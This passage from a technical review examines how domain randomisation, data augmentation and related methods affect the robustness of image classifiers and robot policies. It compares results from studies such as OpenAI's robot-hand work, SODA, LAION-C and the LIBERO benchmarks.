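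Five networks whose accuracy came mainly from their design or from extra data showed no consistent change in error from ImageNet-C to the new set, so the new set was not simply harder. One went from 44.5% to 41.1%, another from 38.1% to 39.2%.

Making a model robust to one kind of visual change can make it worse at handling another. In a test on small photographs, Patch Gaussian raised the error on simulated colour fringes from 42.9% to 59.5%, while AugMix lowered it to 19.2%. Real lenses produce colour fringes but fast renderers leave them out, so a robot trained in simulation could well have this problem.

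### Random colours and moving backgrounds

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, a standard test of this kind of carry-over for agents that choose movements from camera images. An agent learns a task, such as making a simulated figure walk or swinging up a pole, always in the same surroundings. It is then tested with new colours on the figure, floor and background, or with real videos playing in the background. The maximum score is 1,000, and the averages below cover five tasks.

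An agent trained only in the unchanged surroundings averaged 568 with new colours and 521 with videos. Hansen and Wang trained a second agent on the random colours by ordinary domain randomisation, and it averaged 503 with videos, no better than the first. However, randomisation kept the second agent from learning some of the tasks well, so its low score alone doesn't show that robustness to colours failed to carry over to videos.

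Their own method, SODA, avoids that problem. The part of the network that reads images learns to give the same output for a frame and an altered copy of it, much like the penalty Slaoui and colleagues used. The part that chooses movements trains only on unaltered frames. Hansen and Wang tried it with two alterations. The first passes the frame through a random filter, which changes colours and textures but keeps shapes. An agent trained this way did well with new colours but averaged only 583 with videos. The second blends the frame half and half with an unrelated photograph. That agent averaged 826 with new colours and 810 with videos.

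Robustness carried over mostly in one direction. Training on blended photographs prepared the agent for plain recolouring, although the two look quite different, but training with random filters gave little protection against videos. Hansen and Wang suggest that the filters vary less because they miss local changes in colour and texture. A blended photograph tints every region of the frame, so it also adds a good deal of colour variation.

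The same agent did worse when more of the scene changed. In the easier video test, only the sky behind the figure changes, while in the harder one, the video replaces the whole background. From the easier test to the harder one, the photograph-trained agent's walking score fell from 768 to 381, and that of the agent without varied training fell from 606 to 56. Hansen and Wang found that their comparison agents tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in training and be missing in the test.

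Random colours looked more useful in their robot-arm task, which involved pushing a cube to a target. With video backgrounds, the agent trained on random colours scored 7.0 and the agent trained without randomisation scored 0.9, where a score of 25 means the cube spent over half the time at its target. This is weak evidence, because the scores varied by about as much as the difference between them. But it fits the result for the humanoid robot DoorMan, where solid colours with varied lighting worked about as well as a full library of realistic materials.

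### From colours to geometry

*A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) added tests that rotate or shift the image. Methods that coped with new colours and video backgrounds, which leave the figure in the same place in the image, largely failed these tests. This had gone unnoticed because earlier benchmarks mostly tested appearance.

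A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture. It can learn to give the same output for a red floor and a blue one, but its output changes when the picture rotates. In SVEA, a leading method of the time, the part that chooses movements was trained only on unaltered frames. It relied on the image-reading part to remove the effect of any alteration, which works for colours but cannot work for rotations, so adding rotated images to the rest of the training didn't help much. Almuzairee and colleagues also trained the movement-choosing part on altered frames, which made the agents much more robust to both kinds of change.

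The robot arms of Dai and colleagues, which trained with random surface colours and failed when the camera moved, fit the same pattern.

Current work still focuses on variation in appearance. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) trains on an equal mixture of random filters and blended photographs and tests on the DMControl benchmark and on robot tasks.

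### From artificial changes to natural ones

Programmers add noise, filters and random textures to images on purpose, whereas real photographs vary with new photographers, rooms and seasons, in ways nobody can fully list in advance. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers in 213 test conditions to test whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones.

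A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test, which can pass for robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore define *effective robustness* as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test. The function β gives the changed-test accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy usually reach. If a model falls from 90% to 76%, and ordinary models at 90% also fall to 76%, its effective robustness is zero, even if it scores higher on the changed test than a weaker model that falls from 80% to 75%.

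Effective robustness on artificial distortions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for the original test set. One therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to fool a network, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. Networks trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on newly collected photographs.

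The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, but the gains were mostly small. A network that used 300 million extra images reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another trained on the same collection gained nothing. Quantity alone did not help, since effective robustness stayed the same when Taori and colleagues cut the ordinary training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, although accuracy fell.

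The gains were much larger on a test of sculptures, paintings and other artistic versions of familiar objects. Models trained with extra data gained up to 29 points of effective robustness, and combining DeepAugment with AugMix gained 11 points without extra data. So robustness to artificial changes sometimes carries over to natural images. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether the artificial and natural changes resemble each other, which would also explain why studies using different test sets reached opposite conclusions. They did not test this explanation on natural images.

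### What large pretrained models change

The strongest case for diverse pretraining came after these studies, from models such as CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. CLIP classified sketches and paintings far more accurately than earlier classifiers trained mostly on photographs, and many researchers took this as evidence that it could generalise to unseen styles.

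Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, checked whether the styles were really unseen. They trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions such as sketches and paintings, then applied it to LAION, a public collection of web images like those CLIP learns from. After duplicates were removed, at least 7.9% of the images, about 16 million, were renditions. They could confirm only 0.4% in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train the earlier classifiers. An earlier check had removed images that closely matched the test pictures and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions.

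When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did markedly worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent extrapolation was therefore interpolation, because its web training data already included pictures in the test styles. This is still useful to a robot designer, since the effective training range includes the pretraining data as well as the simulated scenes. But it doesn't assure robustness to changes that are rare in web images, such as the view from a badly mounted wrist camera.

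The distortion benchmarks have the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on them outside their training range. They designed six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, one that cuts it into bent vertical strips and one that covers it with unrelated stickers. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, computed from a pretrained network's features, the new set was about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40.

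Nine models pretrained on the same web collection varied much more in accuracy on LAION-C than on older out-of-range benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with about 10. Pretraining on the same data evidently doesn't guarantee equal robustness.

The best of the 58 models nevertheless matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers. In 2018, people had outperformed networks on nearly every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tested. Images resembling mosaics or stickers must be much rarer in LAION than blurred ones, although a larger feature distance doesn't prove that they are absent. The models' performance is therefore the best evidence that large pretrained models can handle distortions well beyond their usual training images, and domain contamination explains only part of their success.

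### Carry-over in robot policies

A robot policy can face noise in both what it sees and how it moves. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested carry-over between the two on π₀, the pretrained vision-language-action model that Xing and colleagues also used. A version trained only against errors in its movements became more robust to dead pixels in the camera image, and one trained only against disturbed inputs did better when its movements contained random noise or a constant error. A version trained against both beat each of these on 14 of 17 disturbances, so the carry-over was only partial.

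Dead pixels and motor errors can both push the arm off its intended path. The researchers think that training against movement errors helps the policy counter the drift that bad images cause. If so, two changes that are unrelated as images can still be related through their effects, and a measure based on image features would miss the connection.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested robot policies on altered scenes and found that those pretrained on more diverse data also held up better against several kinds of change, though it did not separate the effect of the data from other differences between the policies. Robustness still depends on the kind of change. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven current policies kept on average 78% of their normal success rate when a distractor appeared, but only 33% when something blocked the view.

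### Similarity or diversity

For changes in how an image looks, similarity between training and test images in the model's own features predicts robustness better than the variety of the training images does. Variety seems to help largely because it makes a close example more likely. Mintun and colleagues separated closeness from variety by drawing 100,000 of AugMix's image alterations and ranking them by distance from the test distortions. Training on about 1,000 chosen at random worked as well as the full method, which would generate about 5 million. Training on only the closest ones improved accuracy by about one point, and training on only the farthest ones lowered it by about five.

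A training set therefore needs some scenes close to deployment, but they don't have to make up much of it. This requirement is milder than the one implied by the bound of Chen and colleagues, which loosens as the share of such scenes shrinks. At least in image recognition, adding unhelpful variants also does little harm as long as helpful ones are present. Variety does more harm when agents learn by trial and error. The agents that Hansen and Wang trained on random colours, for example, failed to master their tasks.

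Similarity is of limited use as a predictor because calculating it requires examples of the change expected in deployment, which a designer can often add to the training set. Similarity also predicted robustness poorly for brightness. The performance of the best models on LAION-C suggests that a sufficiently large model can sometimes succeed without close examples, for reasons that the distance doesn't capture.

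Neither predictor has much support when the camera is moved or rotated. Viewpoint changes were among the most damaging to the policies in *LIBERO-Plus*, even though those policies were pretrained, and training on varied colours did not prepare agents for rotated images. The robot studies measured success under each change but not how similar the changes were in the policy's features, so the link between similarity and carry-over in robots is still inferred from image recognition.

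## How wide should the range be, and how is it chosen?

Designers who can't predict the conditions a model will face in use have to randomise widely to get training scenes close to those conditions. But wide ranges slow training and can make it fail, and strong variation can erase a cue the task depends on.

### Evidence for wide ranges

The clearest case for wide ranges comes from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's paper on a robot hand trained in simulation. Before attempting the cube, the researchers used a simpler task in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 targets in a row. Most of the randomised factors were physical, such as friction, gravity and the delay before a motor responds.

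OpenAI compared ranges that people had tuned by hand with ranges that an algorithm had widened during training. The measure of width was the average logarithm of the ranges,

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big)$$

where factor i varies between φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ, and d is the number of factors. A rise of 0.69 means that the ranges are twice as wide on average. The table gives the mean number of targets reached.

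| Training ranges | Average log width | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The hand-tuned policy and the "large" automatic one make the fairest comparison because they had the same training time and settings. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average. The hand-tuned policy did slightly better in simulation, where all the tests drew from the hand-tuned ranges, but on the robot it averaged 2.7 targets, against 13.3 for the automatic policy. Each real figure rests on only ten trials, but the gap is nearly three times its standard error. The policies trained on the two widest ranges did even better, but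 OpenAI trained them for longer and with more computing power, so the improvement can't all be credited to the extra width.

In an earlier project, a policy trained on the hand-tuned ranges averaged 18.8 targets on the robot. When OpenAI ran the same policy again after changing both the robot and the simulator, it averaged 4.0. Months of tuning had fitted the ranges to the first set-up, and they were too narrow for the second.

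The same project trained a network to estimate the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. Without randomisation, its average orientation error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Random guesses would be off by about 126° on average if all orientations were equally likely, so on real images the network was no better than guessing at orientation. With randomisation, the error was 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

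### What wide ranges cost in training

Slaoui and colleagues' pole-balancing agent did worse when its background colours came from a larger set. Randomisation failed completely in their harder task, which was to drive a car around a track while part of the background took any colour a screen can show. An agent trained this way never learned to drive, and neither did one trained only on the backgrounds where its score was below average. A third agent trained on the ordinary background alone, with the penalty on differences between a frame and its recoloured copy. It learned to drive and kept its skill across the random colours, and a stronger penalty gave better scores.

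Even when training succeeds, a randomised agent may behave differently from scene to scene. Slaoui and colleagues show this in a tiny grid with two equally good paths to the goal and an extra input that took one of two values but had no effect on the game. The randomised agent followed the same path under both values 86% of the time. Otherwise, it had evidently learned two solutions to one task. The agent with the penalty always followed the same path. Such differences are harmless in a grid, but a robot that handles a cup differently under a new lamp is hard to test.

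Where the penalty is applied in the network also matters. When Slaoui and colleagues applied it to the agent's final choice of action instead of an internal layer, a stronger penalty made behaviour more consistent but worsened training.

OpenAI tested more systematically how the width of the range affects training time. It froze the ranges at four of the widths its algorithm had reached and trained new block-turning policies from scratch on each. Training took longer on wider fixed ranges, and all four runs were slower than one whose ranges grew as the policy improved. OpenAI suspects that a hard enough task with a wide enough range can't be learned from scratch at all, because the agent hardly ever earns a reward to learn from. The car-racing failure may be an example.

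Expanding the ranges also takes a lot of compute. The Rubik's cube policy was trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, using 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines over several months.

These failures come from learning by trial and error. A network trained on labelled images receives the right answer for every image, however strange it looks, so wide ranges are less likely to stop it from learning. Wide ranges still reduce its in-range performance, as in the two-cue example.

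### When variation removes the answer

A wide range does more lasting damage when it covers a property that the task needs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied a method that shows this clearly in *Network Randomization*. In each round of training, they passed the images through a small filter layer with new random weights, the kind of recolouring filter that Hansen and Wang later used. On average, one image in ten went through unchanged. A penalty like that of Slaoui and colleagues pulled the network's internal response to the altered image towards its response to the original.

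The random layer worked well where colour was a misleading cue. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 40% with ordinary training, which is worse than guessing, and 84% with the random layer. Removing colour from the pictures gave 71%.

The random layer also beat a small amount of ordinary domain randomisation. In a maze game, an agent trained with one style of floor and wall scored 55 in unseen styles, one trained with 16 styles scored 218, and one trained with a single style and the random layer scored 358. The 16 styles combined only four floors with four walls, so the result suggests that endless variety works better than a handful of variants, but it is weak evidence about how the layer would compare with a large texture library.

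Lee and colleagues expect their method to fail when an agent must collect good objects and avoid bad ones that differ only in colour, because recolouring the scene at random removes that difference. They argue that the method should still work on other tasks that depend on colour. For example, an agent can still match a coloured key to a door of the same colour, because the recolouring changes both in the same way.

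Lee and colleagues tested a colour-dependent task by putting a gold coin and a silver coin in a CoinRun level and rewarding the agent only for the gold one. The agent did well, even with unseen backgrounds, but this is limited reassurance because the level layout never changed. Lee and colleagues attribute the success to other cues, such as the coin's location. Randomisation had weakened the colour cue that defined the task, and the agent apparently learned to rely on a fixed factor instead. The same shortcut made Langosco and colleagues' agent run past the coin.

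Texture can also contain information that a network needs. In *Texture Learning Domain Randomization for Domain Generalized Segmentation*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2023) trained networks on video game images to label every pixel of a street scene as road, pavement, building and so on. Randomisation repainted each training image in the style of an unrelated photograph but preserved its edges, which teaches a network to rely on shape. But road, pavement and terrain have similar shapes and appear in similar places, so a network needs texture to tell them apart.

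The table shows accuracy on images from other sources, two of which are real. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over the categories.

| Training images | Cityscapes (real) | Mapillary (real) | SYNTHIA (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 36.1 | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| Repainted only | 39.5 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| Both | 43.6 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
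| Both, with texture training | 47.6 | 48.8 | 39.4 |

Repainting the images raised the score on real streets but lowered it on simulated ones. Adding the original images back never lowered the score, and on Cityscapes it raised the score by more than repainting had.

The extra texture training uses *Gram matrices*, which measure how strongly each pair of the network's features occurs together, regardless of their position in the image. One penalty keeps these matrices close to those of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, so that the model doesn't memorise the game's asphalt textures. Another penalty trains the network on textures from the style photographs.

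The errors changed as expected from the argument. On Cityscapes, the network trained on repainted images alone labelled 28% of pavement pixels and 12% of terrain pixels as road. The full method reduced these shares to 20% and 7%. Kim and colleagues note that textures differ more between game and reality for some categories than for others, and that their method treats all categories alike.

The range of a factor should therefore end where the correct answer changes. A robot told to fetch the red cup can train on many shades of red, but not on a blue cup with the same instruction. The results of Lee and of Kim also support leaving some training images unaltered. In Lee and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, leaving one image in ten unaltered gave the best results in unseen settings.

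### Letting performance set the range

OpenAI's method, *automatic domain randomisation*, starts with no variation and lets the model's performance decide how far each factor may vary. For the robot policy, both edges of every range start at the value measured on the real robot. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one factor at random, and either the lower or the upper edge of its range.
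2. Build a scene with that factor exactly at the edge and every other factor drawn from its current range, and run the model on it.
3. Store the score with earlier scores for the same edge. Once there are enough, take their average and clear the store.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, move the edge outwards by one step. If it is below a low threshold, move the edge inwards. Otherwise leave it where it is.

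Between evaluations, the algorithm makes training scenes by drawing a value for each factor from its current range. A policy's score is the number of successes in an attempt, and an image network's score is the share of images on which every estimate falls within a target error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is learning to locate a cup and that lamp brightness currently varies from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal. The thresholds for widening and narrowing the range are 80% and 50%, each decision uses 200 images, and each change moves an edge by 0.05. The algorithm tests the upper edge by fixing brightness at 1.2 while textures and camera positions vary as usual. The network's estimate is close enough on 172 images (86%), so the edge moves to 1.25. At 1.25, it is close enough on 130 (65%), so the edge stays. If a wider texture range later makes the whole task harder and the count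 drops to 90 (45%), the edge moves back to 1.2. The algorithm tracks the lower edge's results separately and moves it independently.

Each edge of the range stops expanding where the model's performance becomes too poor, which may be far from the limits of the real world. If the model performs well at up to three times normal brightness, the range will grow to that level, whether the factory's maximum is 1.5 times normal or four.

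The thresholds are also weak evidence of performance on extreme combinations, because each test sets only one factor to the edge of its range. With ten independent factors, the chance that a random scene has all of them in the highest fifth of their ranges is about one in ten million.

Choosing the ranges automatically helped much less with images than with physics. OpenAI trained networks to estimate the block's position and orientation from images, using either hand-tuned or automatic ranges for about the same training time, and then tested them on real images. With automatic ranges, the orientation error fell from 5.19° to 5.09° and the position error from 8.5 to 7.9 mm. The hand-tuned visual ranges were apparently already wide enough for that camera set-up.

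### Searching inside the range, and measuring its breadth

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ranges the designer set but changes how often the simulator samples each part of them. In its simplest example, an agent lands a spacecraft whose main engine strength varies from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weaker engines make landing harder. Every agent could land with engines stronger than 12, even one trained only on the default, so about two-thirds of uniform samples fall on settings from which the agent has little left to learn. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range than one trained on all of it.

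Designers rarely know in advance which settings are hard, so Mehta and colleagues train a second system to find them. It proposes a setting, and the agent plays both there and in the default game. The more easily a classifier can tell the two recordings apart, the higher the second system's reward. It therefore learns to propose settings where the agent behaves unusually, which serves as a stand-in for difficulty. Once the agent handles a setting well, its recordings resemble those from the default game, so the reward drops and the system moves on to other settings. In the landing game, the system sampled settings roughly evenly for the first 650,000 of the million training steps, then concentrated on strong engines, and finally on weak ones.

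The active method also helped a little beyond the training range. In a task where a simulated arm pushes a puck, training covered friction and damping from 0.67 to 1 times the default, and tests went down to half the default. The active method beat uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions. On two small real robots, it did as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less between training runs.

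The search can go wrong if the designer's range includes impossible settings. When Mehta and colleagues let engine strength go down to 6, the search concentrated on engines too weak to land with, and the agent learned nothing useful. A lamp so dim that the cup is invisible would probably have the same effect. The regret measure that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used avoids this in principle, because no policy can earn much reward in an impossible level, so the agent has no regret there. Mehta and colleagues point out that the lopsided sampling is also useful, because the designer can see from it which part of the range is faulty before anyone runs a real robot.

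*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) presents DORAEMON, a method that sets one condition for the whole distribution instead of testing each edge. It looks for the broadest distribution of scenes p_φ on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(p_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{success}(\phi)\ge\alpha$$

Here ℋ is entropy, which measures the breadth of the distribution, and α is the required success rate. The distribution stops widening when the policy can no longer maintain that rate. Like active domain randomisation, the method varies physics rather than images.

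For uniform ranges, entropy depends on the logarithm of each width, so widening any range by a tenth adds the same amount of entropy. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of attempts and the required rate is 80%. If widening the lighting range by a tenth lowers success by 1 point and widening the camera range by a tenth lowers it by 5, the method will use most of the 10-point margin to widen the lighting range. The camera range stays narrow because camera changes are difficult for the policy, even if a moved camera is the most likely problem in deployment. To prevent this, a designer would have to set a minimum camera range by hand.

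### Factors that nobody listed

All three methods adjust only the factors that the designer specified. If the simulator has lamps but no windows, widening the ranges will never produce a patch of sunlight on the table. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem for physics by using untrained random networks to disturb the simulation, in place of unmodelled effects. Lee and colleagues' random layer does something similar for images, varying textures without anyone having to list them. But neither technique covers every kind of change. For example, filtering an image's colours doesn't show the scene from another angle.

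Slaoui and colleagues' penalty has the same limit. They trained agents on half of all background colours, then tested them on shades of grey from white to black. Both the ordinary randomised agent and the one with the penalty did badly on greys outside the training range. Slaoui and colleagues conclude that the training range should be as large as possible and include the real scene.

### Placing the range near the real scene

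A designer who knows something about where a system will be used can also try to make the training scenes resemble that place. *Structured randomisation* does this for layouts by varying a scene within rules about how such scenes look, so that cars stand on roads and cups stand on tables. *AffordSim* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of this kind in a simulator for robot arms. A language model turns a task description into a list of objects and relations, such as "inside" or "on top of", and the simulator varies the objects' positions within those constraints. Li and colleagues tested backgrounds, but not what the layout rules contribute to real-world success.

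They take 10 to 20 photographs of the real workspace and build a 3D reconstruction, which they can render from any angle as the background behind the simulated robot and objects. To compare this with random textures, they trained five kinds of policy to put a banana on a plate and tested each in ten real trials per setting. One policy never succeeded. The table shows the best policy, a pretrained vision-language-action model called π₀.₅, and the total for the four that sometimes succeeded. Object position varied in training in every row except the last, and lighting varied in all of them.

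| Training scenes | π₀.₅ | Four policies together |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged background | 3 of 10 | 7 of 40 |
| Random textures as background | 4 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| Reconstructed background | 5 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| Reconstructed background, fixed object position | 1 of 10 | 2 of 40 |

The reconstruction beat random textures by one success in ten trials for the best policy and two in forty overall, which could easily be chance. Varying the objects' positions mattered far more, consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding on table height.

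Li and colleagues also varied how wide an area the banana could start in during training. In the real test, it always started within a 10 cm window.

| Training window | Demonstrations | π₀.₅ | Four policies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 300 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 40 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 40 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 40 |

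Success rose until the training window was twice as wide as the deployment window, then levelled off. A margin makes sense because it absorbs small mismatches between simulated and real positions, and because without one, an object near the edge of the deployment window has similar training examples on only one side. However, the number of demonstrations grew with the area of the window, so tripling the width took nine times as many, and the gain may come partly from the extra data. The differences in success between neighbouring widths are also too small to be reliable.

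*RoboRender* keeps the simulator's movements and replaces its images. For each simulated recording, a video model uses the depth of every pixel, a picture of the robot alone and a written description of the scene to produce realistic video. The objects and the robot stay where they were, so the recorded movements remain correct. The video model was trained on about 130,000 real robot recordings, so the method needs real data, though not from the place where the robot will be used.

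The comparison used the same simulated recordings in three forms: raw, with random textures and lighting, and as generated video. A separate copy of π₀.₅ was trained on each set and then attempted eight real tasks ten times each. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Raw simulation | Random textures and lighting | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pick-and-place tasks, cluttered table | 20 | 33 | 68 |
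| The same four tasks, no clutter | 48 | 70 | 80 |
| Opening a fridge and a drawer | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| All eight tasks | 10 | 20 | 71 |

The overall gap of 51 points overstates the advantage of realistic images, because the policy trained on generated videos saw distractors in training and the randomised policy did not. In tests without distractors, the two policies' success rates were within 10 points of each other, a gap that could be chance with 40 trials each. A fairer baseline would have randomised distractors too, though Jin and colleagues found that doing so helped only slightly.

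The opening tasks are stronger evidence for realistic images. The robot has to find a handle that has nearly the same texture as the door, and training with random textures never led to success. Plain randomisation can still work on such precise tasks. DoorMan opened most unseen doors after training with solid colours and varied lighting, though it learned by trial and error and those tests were apparently simulated.

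Even realistic images need to vary. When the researchers used half of the simulated recordings and made one video from each, the policies never opened the fridge or the drawer. With two differently described videos per recording, the average success rate rose to 65%. Pick-and-place success rose less, from 48% to 58%, and a third video added nothing.

The quality of the video model also matters. Policies trained on video from one general-purpose model opened the drawer in 30% of attempts and never opened the fridge, while policies trained on another model's video never succeeded at either task. Because the movements come from the simulator, the method can't correct errors in the simulator's physics, which rules out many tasks with soft objects.

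### Training for invariance directly

The approaches so far change the training scenes, and *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) also changes what the model learns from them. It uses still scenes, which a simulator can render from many angles, under varied lighting and with many distractors, without calculating any movement. These images are much easier to vary than demonstrations, but they can't teach a robot how to move, so the policy trains on real demonstrations at the same time.

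The method compares pairs of images through the policy's internal description z of each. If two images show the same situation under different conditions, training reduces the squared distance ‖z₁ − z₂‖². If they show different situations, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\ 0.5-\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert^2\big)$$

which pushes the descriptions apart until their squared distance reaches 0.5, and then has no further effect. Without this second part, a model could satisfy the first by giving every image the same description. Two further exercises ask the model to work out how the camera moved between two views and to mark where the important objects are. Removing these exercises lowered the success rate by about 29 percentage points on average.

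On real robot arms, with tasks such as putting a pen in a cup and opening a tap, the method raised success by about 40% over ordinary imitation across new camera positions, lighting and distractors. It also did 18% better than adding pictures from image generators to the demonstrations. The generators could produce views rotated by about 30° but failed at larger angles, a limit that simulators don't have.

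A further test shows that the training objective matters as well as the data. Yang and colleagues added recordings from DROID, a large public collection, to their demonstrations. Ordinary training on the combined data succeeded in roughly 20 to 30% of trials with new camera positions. Adding the invariance objectives raised success by 40 points, to 60% on one task and 70% on another.

Under new camera positions, success rose from 27% with 100 still scenes to 43% with 10,000, or only about 8 points for each tenfold increase. Showing each scene under 20 conditions instead of 5 raised it from 38% to 48%. The method covers only the kinds of change in its image pairs, and Yang and colleagues did not design it for entirely new objects.

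### Matching the method to the deployment

Automatic widening suits factors with a natural scale and unknown limits, such as friction or brightness, when simulation takes little compute and the policy learns by trial and error. On the robot hand, it did much better than hand-tuned ranges. No comparable real-robot result supports it for images, and textures have no range limits to widen.

Reconstructing the workspace makes most sense for a robot that will stay in one place. Ten or twenty photographs are easy to take, but they record the room on only one occasion, so the designer still has to vary the lighting. Reconstruction alone will probably not help much, since the difference in Li and colleagues' trials was small.

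Generated video has the best real-robot results for tasks that depend on fine visual detail in places the designer hasn't seen, though it requires a good video model. *DemoFoundry*'s results under altered lighting are consistent with this. A team with real recordings instead of a simulator can redraw them in a similar way, as *ReShoot* does. If a trial run has already shown which changes make the policy fail, adding scenes with those changes to the training set, as researchers have done with data from *LIBERO-Plus*, is more direct than searching for the right range.

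Invariance objectives help most when a policy trains on varied scenes but still behaves differently from scene to scene. They work with any of the other methods because they need only pairs of images of the same situation.

If the designer has no information about deployment, a range that is too wide usually does less harm than one that is too narrow. In the two-cue example, if real lighting shifts the colour reading by up to 3 cm either way, a training range of exactly that width gives an average error of 0.87 cm. A range a third as wide gives 1.32 cm, and one three times as wide gives 0.97 cm. The calculation assumes that training finds the best solution and that the task doesn't depend on the colour itself. The first assumption can fail for an agent that learns by trial and error, as it did in car racing, so it is safer to start with a narrow range and widen it as the agent improves.

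## How do narrow ranges produce test scores that mislead?

Designers usually judge a training range by a test score. In the two-cue example, the model that scored higher on the in-range test did worse than the other once the lighting shifted. Robot benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Even a test that goes beyond the training range can make a model look better than it is if the test runs in the simulator that produced the training data, lets the model keep using its shortcut, or changes only one factor at a time.

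### Tests that repeat the training conditions

LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark for vision-language-action models, consists of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Models learn these tasks from demonstrations in fixed scenes. Although nobody set randomisation ranges for the scenes, any factor that never varies in the demonstrations is still a fixed factor. LIBERO results are therefore evidence about narrow training data in general, not about deliberate randomisation.

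Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to see. The instructions, objects, backgrounds and success criteria are the same. Many models score above 90% on this test.

Zhou and colleagues then altered the salad dressing task. When they swapped the bottle for alphabet soup, the model grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the model closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still went for the salad dressing. These are single examples, but position had a systematic effect. OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, and π₀ fell to zero success soon after the target moved more than 0.2 units on the simulator's scale. The newer π₀.₅ kept some success until about 0.4.

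Zhou and colleagues also built a benchmark from such changes. In one group of ten tasks with altered object positions, π₀.₅ succeeded in 38% of attempts, and OpenVLA and π₀ in none. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect memorised movements. The position results support that for the two older models. For π₀.₅, the standard test is better described as measuring interpolation over a very small range, which the model can go somewhat beyond.

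### What each change costs

*LIBERO-Plus* tested ten models on LIBERO tasks, changing one of seven factors at a time to measure how much each lowered performance. "Layout" covers both extra objects and a moved target, and "image noise" covers blur and fog. The table shows success rates in per cent for five of the models.

| Change at test time | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀-FAST | UniVLA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
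| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 | 76.5 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 25.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 | 4.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 | 26.8 |
| Layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 | 31.6 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| Camera | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 | 4.1 |

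Averaged over all ten models, changing the camera lowered scores by 62 points, changing the starting pose by 60 and changing the background by 23. Scores in unchanged scenes don't reveal these weaknesses. UniVLA and π₀ score within a point of each other in unchanged scenes, but UniVLA does much better than π₀ from a new starting pose and much worse on noisy images.

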